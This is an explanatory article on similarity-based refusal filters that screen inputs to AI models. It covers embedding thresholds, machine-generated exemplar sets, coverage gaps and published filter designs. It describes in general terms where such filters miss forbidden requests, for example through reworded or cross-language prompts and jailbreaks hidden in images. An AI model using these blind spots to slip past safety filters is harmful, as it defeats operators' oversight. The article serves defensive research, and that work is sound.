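# How Well Machine-Generated Examples Cover Forbidden Content in Similarity-Based Refusal Filters

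## How does a filter refuse by similarity, and what does coverage mean?

A similarity filter screens inputs to a language model and refuses any whose meaning is close to a stored example of forbidden content. Each stored example is an exemplar, and together they form the filter's exemplar set. Operators use these filters to block requests about weapons, attempts to override a model's instructions, or questions unrelated to the product. Increasingly, they have another language model write the exemplars; that model, together with its instructions, is the generator. The share of future forbidden inputs that a generated set will catch is hard to predict, and it depends first on how the filter determines which inputs to refuse.

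### The nearest exemplar decides

The filter compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. An embedding model produces these lists so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The models described in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* return 1,536 or 3,072 numbers per text by default. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

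Write f(x) for the embedding of a text x, scaled to length 1. The operator embeds every exemplar once and stores the results. When an input arrives, the filter embeds it, takes its dot product with each stored embedding and keeps the highest value:

s(x) = max over exemplars e of f(x) · f(e)

The filter refuses an input x if s(x) is at or above a fixed threshold, and otherwise passes it to the model. LMQL's *Defending Against Prompt Injections*, a tutorial for a language-model programming tool, implements this rule in about ten lines of code. The code stores five sentences such as "What is your secret?" and sets the threshold at 0.7.

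Because the rule takes a maximum, one close exemplar is enough to trigger a refusal, however many distant ones there are. Adding an exemplar can therefore only raise scores, which can make the filter refuse more inputs, including permitted ones. The open-source router in vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025), which directs requests to different models, can average the similarities instead of taking the maximum. The documentation of vLLM Semantic Router also describes subtracting the highest similarity to ordinary phrases from the highest similarity to forbidden ones. The sample configuration uses a difference of 0.10 as the trigger.

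Keyword lists are older than similarity filters and take less compute because they need no model. Anyone can also trace which word set off which rule, an advantage that vLLM stresses for audits. But a keyword list catches only the strings on it. Given "how to hack a system" as an exemplar, Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* filter blocks "Tell me how to break into a computer", which a list containing the word "hack" would let through.

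Trained classifiers can also recognise rewordings, but they take more work and time to build and update. Developers of conventional safety classifiers curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand and retrain when the policy changes, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Microsoft offers customers of its Azure moderation service a trainable category that needs at least 50 forbidden samples and up to several hours of training. For urgent incidents, it has a faster version that combines embedding search with a lightweight classifier. A pure similarity filter can use a new exemplar as soon as someone has embedded it. However, a classifier learns the boundary between forbidden and permitted content from examples of both, whereas a similarity filter has only forbidden exemplars and a distance threshold that someone chose.

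### Filters in use

Several companies sell filters of this type as part of gateways, the software through which a firm's applications reach outside models. Kong first shipped one on 11 September 2024, according to the release notes in its *AI Semantic Prompt Guard*. The products call the exemplar set a deny list. Most can also use an allow list, in which case the gateway rejects any input that is not close enough to at least one approved example. If an operator configures both lists, the products described in Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* and API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* reject any input that matches the deny list, even if it also matches the allow list.

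The example sets are often small. MuleSoft's *Configuring a Semantic Service* describes a basic version that accepts ten example utterances per denied topic and an advanced version, backed by a database, that accepts 2,000. API7's gateway scores each message in a conversation separately, because a long, harmless history could lower the score of a short violation.

Operators set the thresholds by hand, and defaults vary. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* defaults to 0.65, with advice to adjust it after watching the filter at work, and Cloud APIM defaults to 0.8. API7 provides no default, and its guide uses 0.47 only because that value happens to separate two test messages under one particular embedding model. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine components that compare texts against a fixed cosine cutoff and found cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95. Those components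 include memory systems and filters for redundant documents, so the range is a poor guide to what a refusal filter should use, but it shows how loosely the number is tied to any common standard.

One reason is that the scale of the scores differs between embedding models. For *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, API7 ran the same probe texts through five embedding models on 1 September 2026. The highest score that an unrelated, ordinary English request reached against an English deny list was 0.198 under one model and 0.542 under another. A threshold of 0.55 refused none of the ordinary requests with the first model and 55% of them with the second. A score of 0.6 therefore has no fixed meaning. It does not mean a 60% chance that the request is malicious, a misreading that API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* release announcement also cautions against.

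### Why language models write the exemplars

These products don't require a generator, because an operator can type the deny list by hand. The sample lists in the manuals contain a handful of phrases. Real forbidden inputs would be the obvious source for a longer list, if operators had them.

Before launch, developers usually have no real examples of forbidden requests. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, wanted to stop users from putting off-topic requests to specialised chatbots but had no users yet to learn from, so they described the problem in words and had a language model write the examples. Where real examples exist, the companies that hold them rarely share them, and privacy makes them scarcer still in health care and finance, as Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backprompting*. Violations may also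 be rare in the available data. At the bank JPMorgan, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, drew 500 harmless queries from the logs of an internal search engine but had a generator write the 500 unsafe ones for training, because human annotation on the scale they needed was too slow and expensive. Some forbidden content has not appeared anywhere yet, so there are no examples of it to collect.

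These research teams train classifiers on generated text, whereas a similarity filter would store it for comparison. They turn to a generator because of the same shortage, and they face the same doubt about its output. Lakara and colleagues concede that it is difficult to ensure that generated data resemble real use in meaning and distribution. *BARRED* (2026), a method for training such classifiers from generated data alone, addresses the similar problem that synthetic sets often fail to capture the full variety of their subject. In a similarity filter, that failure leaves some inputs with no exemplar nearby.

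### Coverage, recall and AUC

The filter's covered region is the set of inputs that score at or above the threshold. Geometrically, each exemplar is the centre of a cap on a sphere, the threshold sets the size of the caps, and the covered region is everything inside at least one cap.

Coverage is the probability that a forbidden input falls in that region, and the false-positive rate is the same probability for a permitted input:

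coverage = P( s(X) ≥ threshold | X is forbidden )

false-positive rate = P( s(X) ≥ threshold | X is permitted )

The coverage gap is the share of forbidden inputs that the filter lets through, which equals one minus coverage. In both formulas, X is an input as it would arrive in use, so inputs that arrive more often count for more. A single common phrasing outside the caps can therefore add a lot to the gap, while a subject that nobody asks about adds nothing, even if it has no exemplars.

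People can't observe coverage directly because live inputs are unlabeled, so they measure recall, also called the true-positive rate. Recall is the share of forbidden inputs in a test set that the filter refuses. It estimates coverage well to the extent that the test set resembles the forbidden inputs that occur in real use. A test set from the same generator as the exemplars may resemble the exemplars much more than it resembles those real inputs.

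Researchers also often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden input scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing methods but doesn't show how much a filter catches at the threshold it uses. Chua and colleagues tested a plain cosine rule on 17,201 generated pairs of chatbot instructions and user requests. The rule flagged a request as off-topic if its similarity to the instructions was too low, so it worked more like an allow list than a deny list. Its AUC was 0.89, but at the chosen threshold its recall was only 0.42, meaning it missed more than half of the off-topic requests. Of the requests it did flag, 97% were off-topic, so the threshold was cautious, and a different one would have raised recall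 at the expense of some precision. A classifier they trained on the same kind of data reached 0.99 on both AUC and recall, but its test data came from the same generator as its training data.

### An example in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows how these quantities trade off against one another. Each text is a direction on a circle, and the filter has two exemplars, at 0° and 40°, with a threshold of 0.9. The angle whose cosine is 0.9 is about 26°, so each exemplar covers 26° on either side, and together they cover the arc from −26° to 66°.

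A forbidden input arrives at 90°. It is 50° away from the nearer exemplar, scores cos 50° = 0.64, and passes.

If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.6, each exemplar covers about 53° to either side, the arc widens to −53° through 93°, and the filter catches the forbidden input at 90°. It also refuses a permitted input at −45°, which scores 0.71. Because the permitted input scores higher than the forbidden one, any threshold that refuses the forbidden input also refuses the permitted one.

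Suppose a test set holds these two inputs and six more:

| Input | Status | Score s(x) | At threshold 0.9 | At threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | forbidden | 0.98 | refused | refused |
| 30° | forbidden | 0.98 | refused | refused |
| 60° | forbidden | 0.94 | refused | refused |
| 90° | forbidden | 0.64 | passes | refused |
| −45° | permitted | 0.71 | passes | refused |
| 120° | permitted | 0.17 | passes | passes |
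| 150° | permitted | −0.34 | passes | passes |
| 180° | permitted | −0.77 | passes | passes |

At a threshold of 0.9, recall is 0.75 and the false-positive rate on this set is zero. At 0.6, recall is 1, but the filter refuses one in four permitted inputs. The AUC is 0.94 at either threshold, because the forbidden input scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a forbidden and a permitted input. Coverage may differ from recall. If half of all forbidden inputs in real use resemble the one at 90° and the other half resemble the remaining three, coverage at a threshold of 0.9 is 0.5, though recall on the test set is 0.75.

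Adding a third exemplar at 90° works better than lowering the threshold. With the threshold back at 0.9, the covered arc runs from −26° to 116°, so the filter refuses all four forbidden inputs and passes the permitted input at −45°. The drawback is that the permitted input at 120° now scores 0.87, up from 0.17, which is just short of refusal.

### Three sources of the gap

There are three possible reasons why there was no exemplar near 90° to begin with, and each requires a different repair.

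The operator may have drawn too few examples. Suppose the generator writes something close to the missed input once in every 100 attempts on average. A set of 100 independent draws then has a 37% chance of containing no such example (0.99 to the power of 100), and a set of 500 has less than a 1% chance. In this case, the operator can fix the problem by generating more examples.

Or the generator may hardly ever produce such content. If it does so once in 100,000 draws on average, 500 draws will miss it 99.5% of the time, and even 100,000 draws will miss it more than a third of the time. Drawing more examples the same way is therefore a poor remedy, and the operator has to change the instructions, use another generator or find examples elsewhere.

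In the remaining case, the exemplar set contains the right meaning, but the embedding model places the input too far from it. The generator has covered the content, so the fix is to change the embedding model, adjust the threshold, or add more wordings of content already in the set.

This division is useful for analysis, but its boundaries are not sharp. There is no natural point between one attempt in a hundred and one in 100,000 at which bad luck becomes a blind spot, and deciding whether an exemplar has "the same meaning" as an input takes judgement. A missed input can also have more than one cause.

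The effect of distance is visible in the same API7 test. The company wrote lists of four exemplars for each of five policies, among them weapons, illicit drugs and the disclosure of personal data. For each embedding model it then chose the lowest threshold that refused no more than 5% of 40 ordinary requests, and counted how many forbidden probes the filter caught as their wording moved away from the exemplars. These are the results for English:

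| Embedding model | Threshold | Near paraphrase | Same intent, rewritten | Same goal, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.47 | 100% | 53% | 20% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.67 | 100% | 93% | 73% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.63 | 100% | 73% | 20% |
| bge-m3 | 0.61 | 100% | 67% | 13% |

Each percentage is based on only 15 probes. At 95% confidence, a result of 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, and the 13% in the bottom row with a rate anywhere from 2% to 40%. The downward slope still appears under all five models and is steep under four. It is less clear how much of the slope is due to the embedding models. Each list has only four exemplars, and some of the missed probes might have matched if the lists were longer. These figures therefore don't separate misses caused by short lists from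 misses caused by the models placing probes too far from the exemplars.

Coverage can drop when the probes and the list are in different languages. With text-embedding-3-large, forbidden English probes had a median score of 0.487 against an English list, above the threshold of 0.43. Chinese probes had a median score of 0.378 against the same English list and 0.463 against a Chinese list. The bge-m3 model showed no such drop. Kong lists the same weakness among its filter's known limitations and advises operators to test the embedding model in the languages their users write.

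Embedding models can also place sentences with different meanings close together. Frias recorded a cosine of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and an instruction to administer it. In a refusal filter, a permitted sentence that differs from an exemplar by one decisive word could score just as high. Frias's audit is small, with 80 pairs in its main corpus, and the better embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well once Frias held the amount of shared wording constant. But such errors limit how far an operator can lower the threshold to catch forbidden requests that are far from the exemplars. Under four of the five models that API7 tested, 44% to 57% of the forbidden probes scored no higher than the highest-scoring ordinary request on a related topic. Under the fifth, gemini-embedding-001, 12% did.

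## How do existing filters generate and use their examples?

API7's test lists held four exemplars per policy. Several research teams have built filters around much larger sets, most of them written by language models. Retrieval Augmented Rejection stores whole documents, while Latent Guard stores words and short phrases. JailDAM also stores phrases, but it doesn't flag an input for being close to one of them.

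### Decoys in a document store

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software embeds the user's question, fetches the closest passages from a document store and gives them to the language model along with the question. Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025) turned this lookup into a filter in *RAR*. They placed decoy documents marked as forbidden among the harmless ones and had the software refuse questions that retrieved decoys. The method needs no training, and it adds no search because the chatbot already performs one.

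A decoy only has to describe the kind of intent that the operator wants to refuse, so that questions with that intent are embedded close to it. It doesn't have to contain dangerous instructions. Buonocore and Parimbelli worked from HarmfulQA, a public collection of 1,960 harmful questions in 10 topics and 98 subtopics. For each subtopic, a language model wrote one document describing the malicious intent behind the questions. The model was a version of DeepSeek R1 without the usual tendency to refuse such requests. The researchers also generated harmless documents to imitate a normal knowledge base, cut the material into 612 passages of 2,000 characters and embedded them.

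The filter uses the share of decoys among the retrieved passages, with a cut-off at one half, and the rank of the highest decoy, with a cut-off at first place. Both depend on whether decoys are closer to the question than the harmless passages are, whereas a plain similarity filter applies a fixed threshold to the similarity score. Adding a harmless document on the same subject may therefore make the filter pass questions that it used to refuse. A question far from everything in the store still has a nearest passage, which may be a decoy. The design also allows a cut-off on similarity, which would bring it closer to a plain similarity filter.

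Buonocore and Parimbelli held back a tenth of each subtopic for the test and compared their filter with the refusals of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general chatbot model, and with Llama Guard 3, a model trained for moderation:

| Filter | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval Augmented Rejection | 88.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 97.8% |
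| Retrieval Augmented Rejection, then Claude | 90.8% | 71.9% |

The decoys caught the most unsafe questions of any single method, but the filter also refused 27% of the safe ones. Mistakes make up a larger share of refusals when forbidden questions are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 questions were forbidden, the filter would, at these rates, refuse 89 of them and about 2,670 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so roughly 97% of its refusals would be mistakes. An operator could choose stricter conditions for refusal, and Buonocore and Parimbelli describe their own setting as conservative. But they chose the cut-offs after seeing how the test questions scored, so results on new questions may be somewhat worse than even these.

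The percentages are consistent with a test set of 196 unsafe questions, two for each subtopic, so every question belongs to a subtopic that has its own decoy. The 88.8% is recall on listed subtopics, and an operator can infer little from it about a forbidden subject missing from the list. To measure recall on unlisted subjects, a test could remove the decoys for some subtopics and then ask the questions that belong to them. Buonocore and Parimbelli name coverage as a key limitation, writing that the system is "only as robust as its negative document library". They propose careful curation, more decoys from uncensored models, and queries collected from real logs.

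### Concepts and their harmless twins

Some image generators use keyword lists to block prompts. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, kept the list but compared embeddings instead of words. Each example in their filter is a concept such as "murder", and the filter blocks a prompt if its embedding is close enough to that of any concept on the list.

Liu and colleagues generated their examples with the language model Mixtral 8x7B. They gave it sample terms for hate and violence and asked for many more kinds, collecting 723 concepts. For each concept, Mixtral wrote image captions of at most 20 words that had to contain the exact concept word. It then rewrote each caption to remove the harm while keeping the rest of the scene. In the paper's illustration, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed". The resulting dataset, CoPro, has 226,104 prompts.

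The team needed the harmless twins to teach the filter a better measure of distance. In an ordinary sentence embedding, the one word that matters is mixed with everything around it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small extra layer on top of the text encoder of CLIP, a model that embeds texts and images in the same space and that many image generators use to read prompts. For each concept, this layer weights the words of the prompt by their relevance to that concept and then computes an embedding. Write g(c) for the embedding of a concept c, and g(x, c) for the embedding of a prompt x computed with c in view. The filter's score is

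s(x) = max over concepts c of cos( g(c), g(x, c) )

and it blocks the prompt if the score exceeds the threshold. This is the familiar nearest-exemplar rule, except that the prompt gets a separate embedding for each exemplar. During training, the layer learns to place a concept near captions that contain it and far from both the harmless twins and the captions about other concepts. With 578 concepts on the list, the check takes about a millisecond.

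Liu and colleagues trained their filter on those 578 concepts and set aside the other 145. On new captions about the training concepts, the AUC was 0.985 when the caption used the concept word and 0.914 when a language model had replaced it with a synonym. Comparing unmodified CLIP embeddings against the same list gave 0.697 and 0.587, so most of the performance came from the learned distance. The harmless twins were essential to that distance. Without them, the AUC was still 0.922 on captions with the exact word but dropped to 0.607 on synonyms, so a filter trained only on forbidden captions had apparently learned to detect the word and little else.

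The filter reached an AUC of 0.944 on the 145 unfamiliar concepts with exact words and 0.913 with synonyms, but the team had put those concepts on the filter's list for this test. The result shows that an operator can add a concept without retraining, but it doesn't show how the filter handles a concept that nobody has listed.

Performance was lower on prompts from other sources, with an AUC of 0.873 on the Unsafe Diffusion dataset and 0.749 on I2P++, which combines ordinary photo captions with unsafe prompts that researchers hand-picked from an AI-image website. The wording of the hand-picked prompts is a likely reason. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) cites a figure that a toxic-language classifier flags only 1.5% of them, because they describe a scene and seldom use offensive words. CoPro's explicit captions, by contrast, always contain the forbidden word because the instructions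 to Mixtral required it.

Liu and colleagues also cut the concept list at random, without retraining, and measured accuracy, the share of all prompts that the filter classified correctly:

| Share of list kept | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P++ | CoPro, training concepts | CoPro, unfamiliar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.868 | 0.867 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.629 | 0.861 | 0.809 |
| 25% | 0.560 | 0.596 | 0.849 | 0.740 |
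| 10% | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.810 | 0.620 |

The two CoPro columns come close to a test of unlisted content. With only a tenth of the list left, about nine in ten of the concepts in the test captions have no entry of their own. Half of the captions are harmless, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy fell most of the way to that level for the unfamiliar concepts but hardly fell for the training concepts, although the filter had only about 58 of its 578 entries. Perhaps many of the missing concepts closely resembled some of those 58. The layer may also have learned what Mixtral's forbidden captions look like, whatever their subject. Liu and colleagues did find that safe and unsafe captions separated in the learned space, though they had trained the layer only to match captions with concepts.

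The losses on outside data are steeper, and halving the list accounts for most of the drop on Unsafe Diffusion. Part of that drop may come from the threshold, because shrinking the list can only lower scores, and a threshold that suits the full list may be too high for a short one. Even so, Liu and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on the concepts in the list. They also warn that data written by a language model may differ from what users type.

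The number of concepts used in training also matters. With 75 concepts instead of 578, the AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.864 on exact words and from 0.914 to 0.845 on synonyms. These figures reflect how well the layer learned to measure distance, which an operator can't improve by adding concepts to the list after training.

A filter with a good AUC can still miss most unsafe prompts at its default threshold. In an independent test, Kim and colleagues ran Latent Guard at that setting on 2,216 unsafe prompts from 14 categories of harm and 2,400 harmless ones. In Standard American English, it caught 37% of the unsafe prompts and blocked 3.8% of the harmless ones. Some of the missed prompts may concern subjects that the concept list lacks, and others may have scored just below the threshold, but the test doesn't distinguish between these cases.

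Kim and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 translate the same prompts into five dialects. In African American Vernacular English, the filter caught 52% of the unsafe prompts and blocked 8% of the harmless ones. In Indian English, both rates fell by two to three points. Random typing errors that moved the embeddings equally far did not raise the catch rate, so the filter seems to respond to features of the dialect itself. Native speakers did not check the translations, but automated comparisons found almost no change in content. An operator who measures the catch rate in one variety of English can't assume it will be the same in another.

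### A model that judges the neighbours

CoPro also supplied the examples for *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a filter at Meta. The system looks up the two safe and two unsafe examples closest to the input. A second model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then classifies the input using those examples as evidence. The team built the library of 7,050 examples by grouping CoPro's prompts into clusters and keeping the one at the centre of each.

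Chen and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking but depends more on how many of the flagged prompts are unsafe. The system scored 1.000 on CoPro's own test prompts and 0.229 on I2P++. The team then added 1,691 examples from the development portions of I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion. With no retraining, the score rose to 0.791 on I2P++ and from 0.917 to 0.985 on Unsafe Diffusion.

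The source of the new examples probably mattered more than their number. With a library of 7,050 generated prompts and their safe counterparts, the system had been nearly ineffective on I2P++. Adding the first 212 outside examples produced about 60% of the total gain on that dataset, averaged over clean and deliberately garbled versions of the prompts. However, the added examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the experiment shows how the filter adapts to a source its operators have already sampled.

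In another experiment, Chen and colleagues swapped the labels in the library, so that safe examples were labeled "unsafe" and vice versa. The model then changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.5% of the safe inputs, but from unsafe to safe on only 12% of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training. The model may therefore refuse a forbidden input even when no exemplar is nearby, which a plain similarity filter can't do.

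### Later filters for image prompts

More recent image filters have also moved away from a single comparison with the nearest concept. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adjust the embeddings with a small trained network, then retrieve several of the closest harmful examples and several of the closest harmless ones. A classifier turns the prompt's distance from each group into a safety score. A prompt near a harmful example can therefore pass if it is even nearer to harmless ones, which a deny list alone doesn't allow. If the score is bad, the system still generates the image but blurs the regions most closely tied to the harmful examples before the user sees it.

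Across four sets of prompts, this method removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in unprotected images. The best competing method, SafeGen, removed 92.7% to 99.4%. Both did worst on the hand-picked I2P prompts. These tests cover only sexual content and score the finished image, so the results depend on both the text filter's recall and the quality of the blurring. The comparison did not include Latent Guard.

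*InGuard* (2026) describes a system that first uses a classifier to rate the prompt for pornography, gore and intellectual property, based on the embeddings that the image generator computes from it. A second component weakens the directions in the embedding that correspond to harmful concepts, and a third inspects the image while it is still forming. The generated or collected prompts serve as training data for the classifier, which uses no stored concepts.

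### Concepts as reference points

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that stores forbidden concepts but learns only from permitted inputs. It is designed for models that accept images as well as text, where an attacker can hide a harmful request inside a picture. The paper assumes that the operator has a written policy but no collection of attacks. For each category in the policy, GPT-4o wrote about 40 concepts of one to four words, such as "Unauthorized access" and "Phishing attempts" for privacy. CLIP embeds the concepts, which form the filter's memory.

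When an input x arrives, the filter compares it with every concept in the memory and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. With f(x) as the embedding of the input, mᵢ as the embedding of concept i, and d as the number of entries in each embedding, the share of concept i is

zᵢ = exp( f(x) · mᵢ / √d ) / Σⱼ exp( f(x) · mⱼ / √d )

The filter does this separately for the text and the image, then joins the two lists of shares into one profile. The profile reflects only relative closeness, so an input equally close to every concept gets the same profile as one equally far from all of them.

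The profile then goes to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Nian and colleagues trained this network only on the profiles of safe inputs, so it reconstructs those well and tends to fail on others. The filter flags an input when the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the profile and its reconstruction, is high.

In a memory with three concepts, for example, safe inputs might have profiles near (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which the autoencoder has learned to reproduce. A new safe input at (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) has an error of about 0.002. An input at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which the network also rebuilds as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), has an error of 0.08. With a threshold of 0.01, the filter flags only the second.

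The concepts are thus reference points that describe where an input lies, and closeness to one of them doesn't by itself cause a refusal. Such a filter misses a forbidden input if its profile looks ordinary, even when the memory contains the right concept, and it flags harmless inputs with unusual profiles. Its coverage depends on the safe training data at least as much as on the list of concepts.

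JailDAM also updates its memory while in use. It subtracts a weighted average of the closest concepts from the new input's embedding. The remainder, which represents what the existing concepts don't account for, replaces the concept that inputs have matched least often. Nian and colleagues give two conflicting conditions for this update. In the description of the method, the trigger is a strong match with some concept, but in the caption of the overview diagram, it is a weak match with the whole memory. Updating on strong matches would refine the memory around harms it already contains, while updating on weak matches would extend it toward unfamiliar inputs.

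On three collections of attacks, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, JailDAM reached AUCs of 0.947, 0.961 and 0.947. The best of the other detectors scored 0.851, 0.862 and 0.908. The test set was modest, with 528 attacks and 218 harmless inputs, all of the latter from a single benchmark of visual questions. FigStep's attacks put written instructions into images. A detector that looks for unusual inputs may partly be recognising such differences in format, and this test doesn't separate that from recognising harm.

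Nian and colleagues varied the number of concepts per category from 5 to 100. The AUC rose sharply between 5 and 15, stayed level up to 40 and then declined slightly. When they switched off the updates, the AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.904 on MM-SafetyBench, from 0.945 to 0.838 on FigStep and from 0.873 to 0.853 on JailBreakV-28K. It is hard to say how much updating helped, because the AUCs with updates on FigStep and JailBreakV-28K are lower here than in the main results, which give 0.961 and 0.947.

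A later paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a detector based on reconstruction error can work without concepts. Its detector uses the protected model's internal activity instead. For each layer, a simple classifier estimates how likely the model is to regard the input as unsafe. An autoencoder then learns what these estimates look like for 320 safe inputs. The AUC was at least 0.9997 for each of five attack methods on three models. But the layer classifiers needed 100 unsafe examples, and the method works only for someone who can read the model's internal activity. JailDAM's generated concepts let an operator with little more than a policy build a detector without either.

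### Topic list, concept list and policy text

In each design, something outside the generator sets a boundary or a starting point, and the generator fills in the rest:

| Filter | Source of the scope | One exemplar | Basis for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval Augmented Rejection | 98 subtopics of a public dataset | a document | share and rank of retrieved decoys |
| Latent Guard | sample terms, extended by Mixtral | a word or short phrase | learned similarity to the nearest concept |
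| Class-RAG | the concepts in CoPro | a prompt with label and explanation | verdict of a language model |
| JailDAM | categories of a written policy | a phrase of one to four words | failure to rebuild the input's profile |

A topic list is the easiest to inspect, because a reader can check 98 entries for gaps. HarmfulQA's topics follow fields of study, such as medicine, geography and philosophy, with subtopics such as physics and cultural anthropology, so the list could easily miss harms that belong to no particular field. Coverage within a subtopic depends on what one generated document happens to describe, which a reader can't tell from the list.

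Latent Guard's concept list divides forbidden content more finely, but Mixtral proposed both the concepts and the captions. If Mixtral left out a kind of harm, the filter has no entry for it and CoPro has no test caption about it, so the AUC of 0.985 can't reflect the omission. Class-RAG used the same data and so has the same gaps, and only the outside collections showed how large they were.

JailDAM has the advantage of starting from a policy text, which states what the operator wants to forbid. The policy sets the categories, but GPT-4o chooses the phrases. These are abstract labels, such as "Money laundering" or "Dark web", while users describe particular situations, often without naming them. JailDAM is also the only one of the four whose scope changes without a decision by the operator. Its updates replace concepts with remainders from live inputs, so the memory drifts away from the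 policy. Reviewers can't check the new entries against the policy because each is a list of numbers with no phrase attached.

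## What can a filter learn from forbidden examples alone?

A plain similarity filter stores only forbidden exemplars, so it has to learn the boundary of forbidden content from examples of that content alone. Statisticians call this one-class classification. *One-class classification* (Tax, 2001) illustrates the idea with fruit. An ordinary classifier trained on apples and pears assigns every object to one of the two, even a lump of dirt. A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the fruit and treats anything outside it as an outlier. The boundary should enclose as much as possible of the known class, called the target class, and as little as possible of everything else.

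For a similarity filter, the target class is the forbidden content, so when a one-class classifier accepts an input as a member of that class, the filter refuses it.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

The support vector data description, which Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, presented, looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the examples. Write φ(xᵢ) for the position of the i-th of l examples, a for the centre of the sphere and R for its radius. As Chang, Lee and Lin restate the problem, the method solves

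minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack ξᵢ is zero for an example inside the sphere and grows as the example moves further outside. The constant C sets the penalty for leaving examples outside. A high C makes the sphere large enough to contain every example, and lowering C shrinks the sphere so that some fall outside. A new input counts as a member of the class if its squared distance from the centre is at most R².

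If the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance from an input's embedding f(x) to the centre a is 1 + ‖a‖² − 2 f(x) · a. An input is inside the sphere exactly when its embedding's dot product with a is high enough. The method compares the input with one central point instead of with every exemplar, so the covered region is a single cap.

One cap fits poorly when forbidden content falls into separate groups. For example, if two exemplars lie on a circle at 0° and 120°, the smallest sphere around both covers the whole arc between them, including a permitted input at 60°. The nearest-exemplar rule with a threshold of 0.9 allows that input, because its similarity to each exemplar is 0.5. Tax and Duin make the boundary more flexible by replacing the dot product with a kernel, another function that measures how alike two examples are. If the kernel's value drops quickly with distance, the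 boundary can follow separate groups.

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, looked for a function that is positive where most of the data lie and negative elsewhere. Their method, the one-class support vector machine, finds a direction w and a cut-off ρ:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νl)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

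An input x counts as a member of the class if w · φ(x) ≥ ρ. The user sets ν, between 0 and 1, to the largest share of the class that may fall outside this boundary.

The parameter ν limits the fraction of training examples that can fall outside the boundary. The limit holds because w, the vector that defines the boundary's direction, is a weighted sum of the l training examples. The weights add up to 1, none can exceed 1/(νl), and every example outside the boundary has that maximum weight, so at most νl examples can be outside. With 200 examples and ν = 0.05, that is at most 10. For new examples from the same source, ν is a target that the method may miss in small samples. When all embeddings have length 1 and the sphere's penalty parameter C equals 1/(νl), the one-class support vector machine and the sphere produce the same boundary.

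Tax's thesis also covers a nearest-neighbour description, which needs no fitting. It finds the example e closest to the input x, then the example e′ closest to e, and accepts x if

‖x − e‖ ≤ ‖e − e′‖

Tax's rule is close to what a similarity filter does. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so a limit on distance is also a limit on similarity. But a similarity filter puts a cap of the same size around every example, whereas Tax's rule puts large caps around isolated examples and small ones around examples with a close neighbour. If a generator writes nearly the same sentence twice, Tax's rule gives each copy a cap too small to catch much besides the other.

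### Misses without false alarms

With any of these methods, an operator can hold back some forbidden examples and count how many fall outside the boundary to estimate how often the filter misses content of that kind. Forbidden examples can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate, which depends on where permitted inputs lie, so a filter that refuses everything would pass any test made only of forbidden examples.

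One-class methods are designed to limit false alarms by keeping the region small, which is why the sphere method minimises R². This works well if everything outside the class is spread evenly through the space, but permitted requests are not spread evenly. In API7's test, some ordinary requests scored as high as many of the forbidden probes. A small region can still contain many permitted requests if it lies where they are common.

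### Calibrating on held-out exemplars

An operator can make the estimate of misses precise. Suppose the operator generates exemplars and stores all but 99 of them in the filter. The filter scores each of the 99 against the stored exemplars, and the operator sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The filter then has at most a 5% chance of missing the next draw from the same generator.

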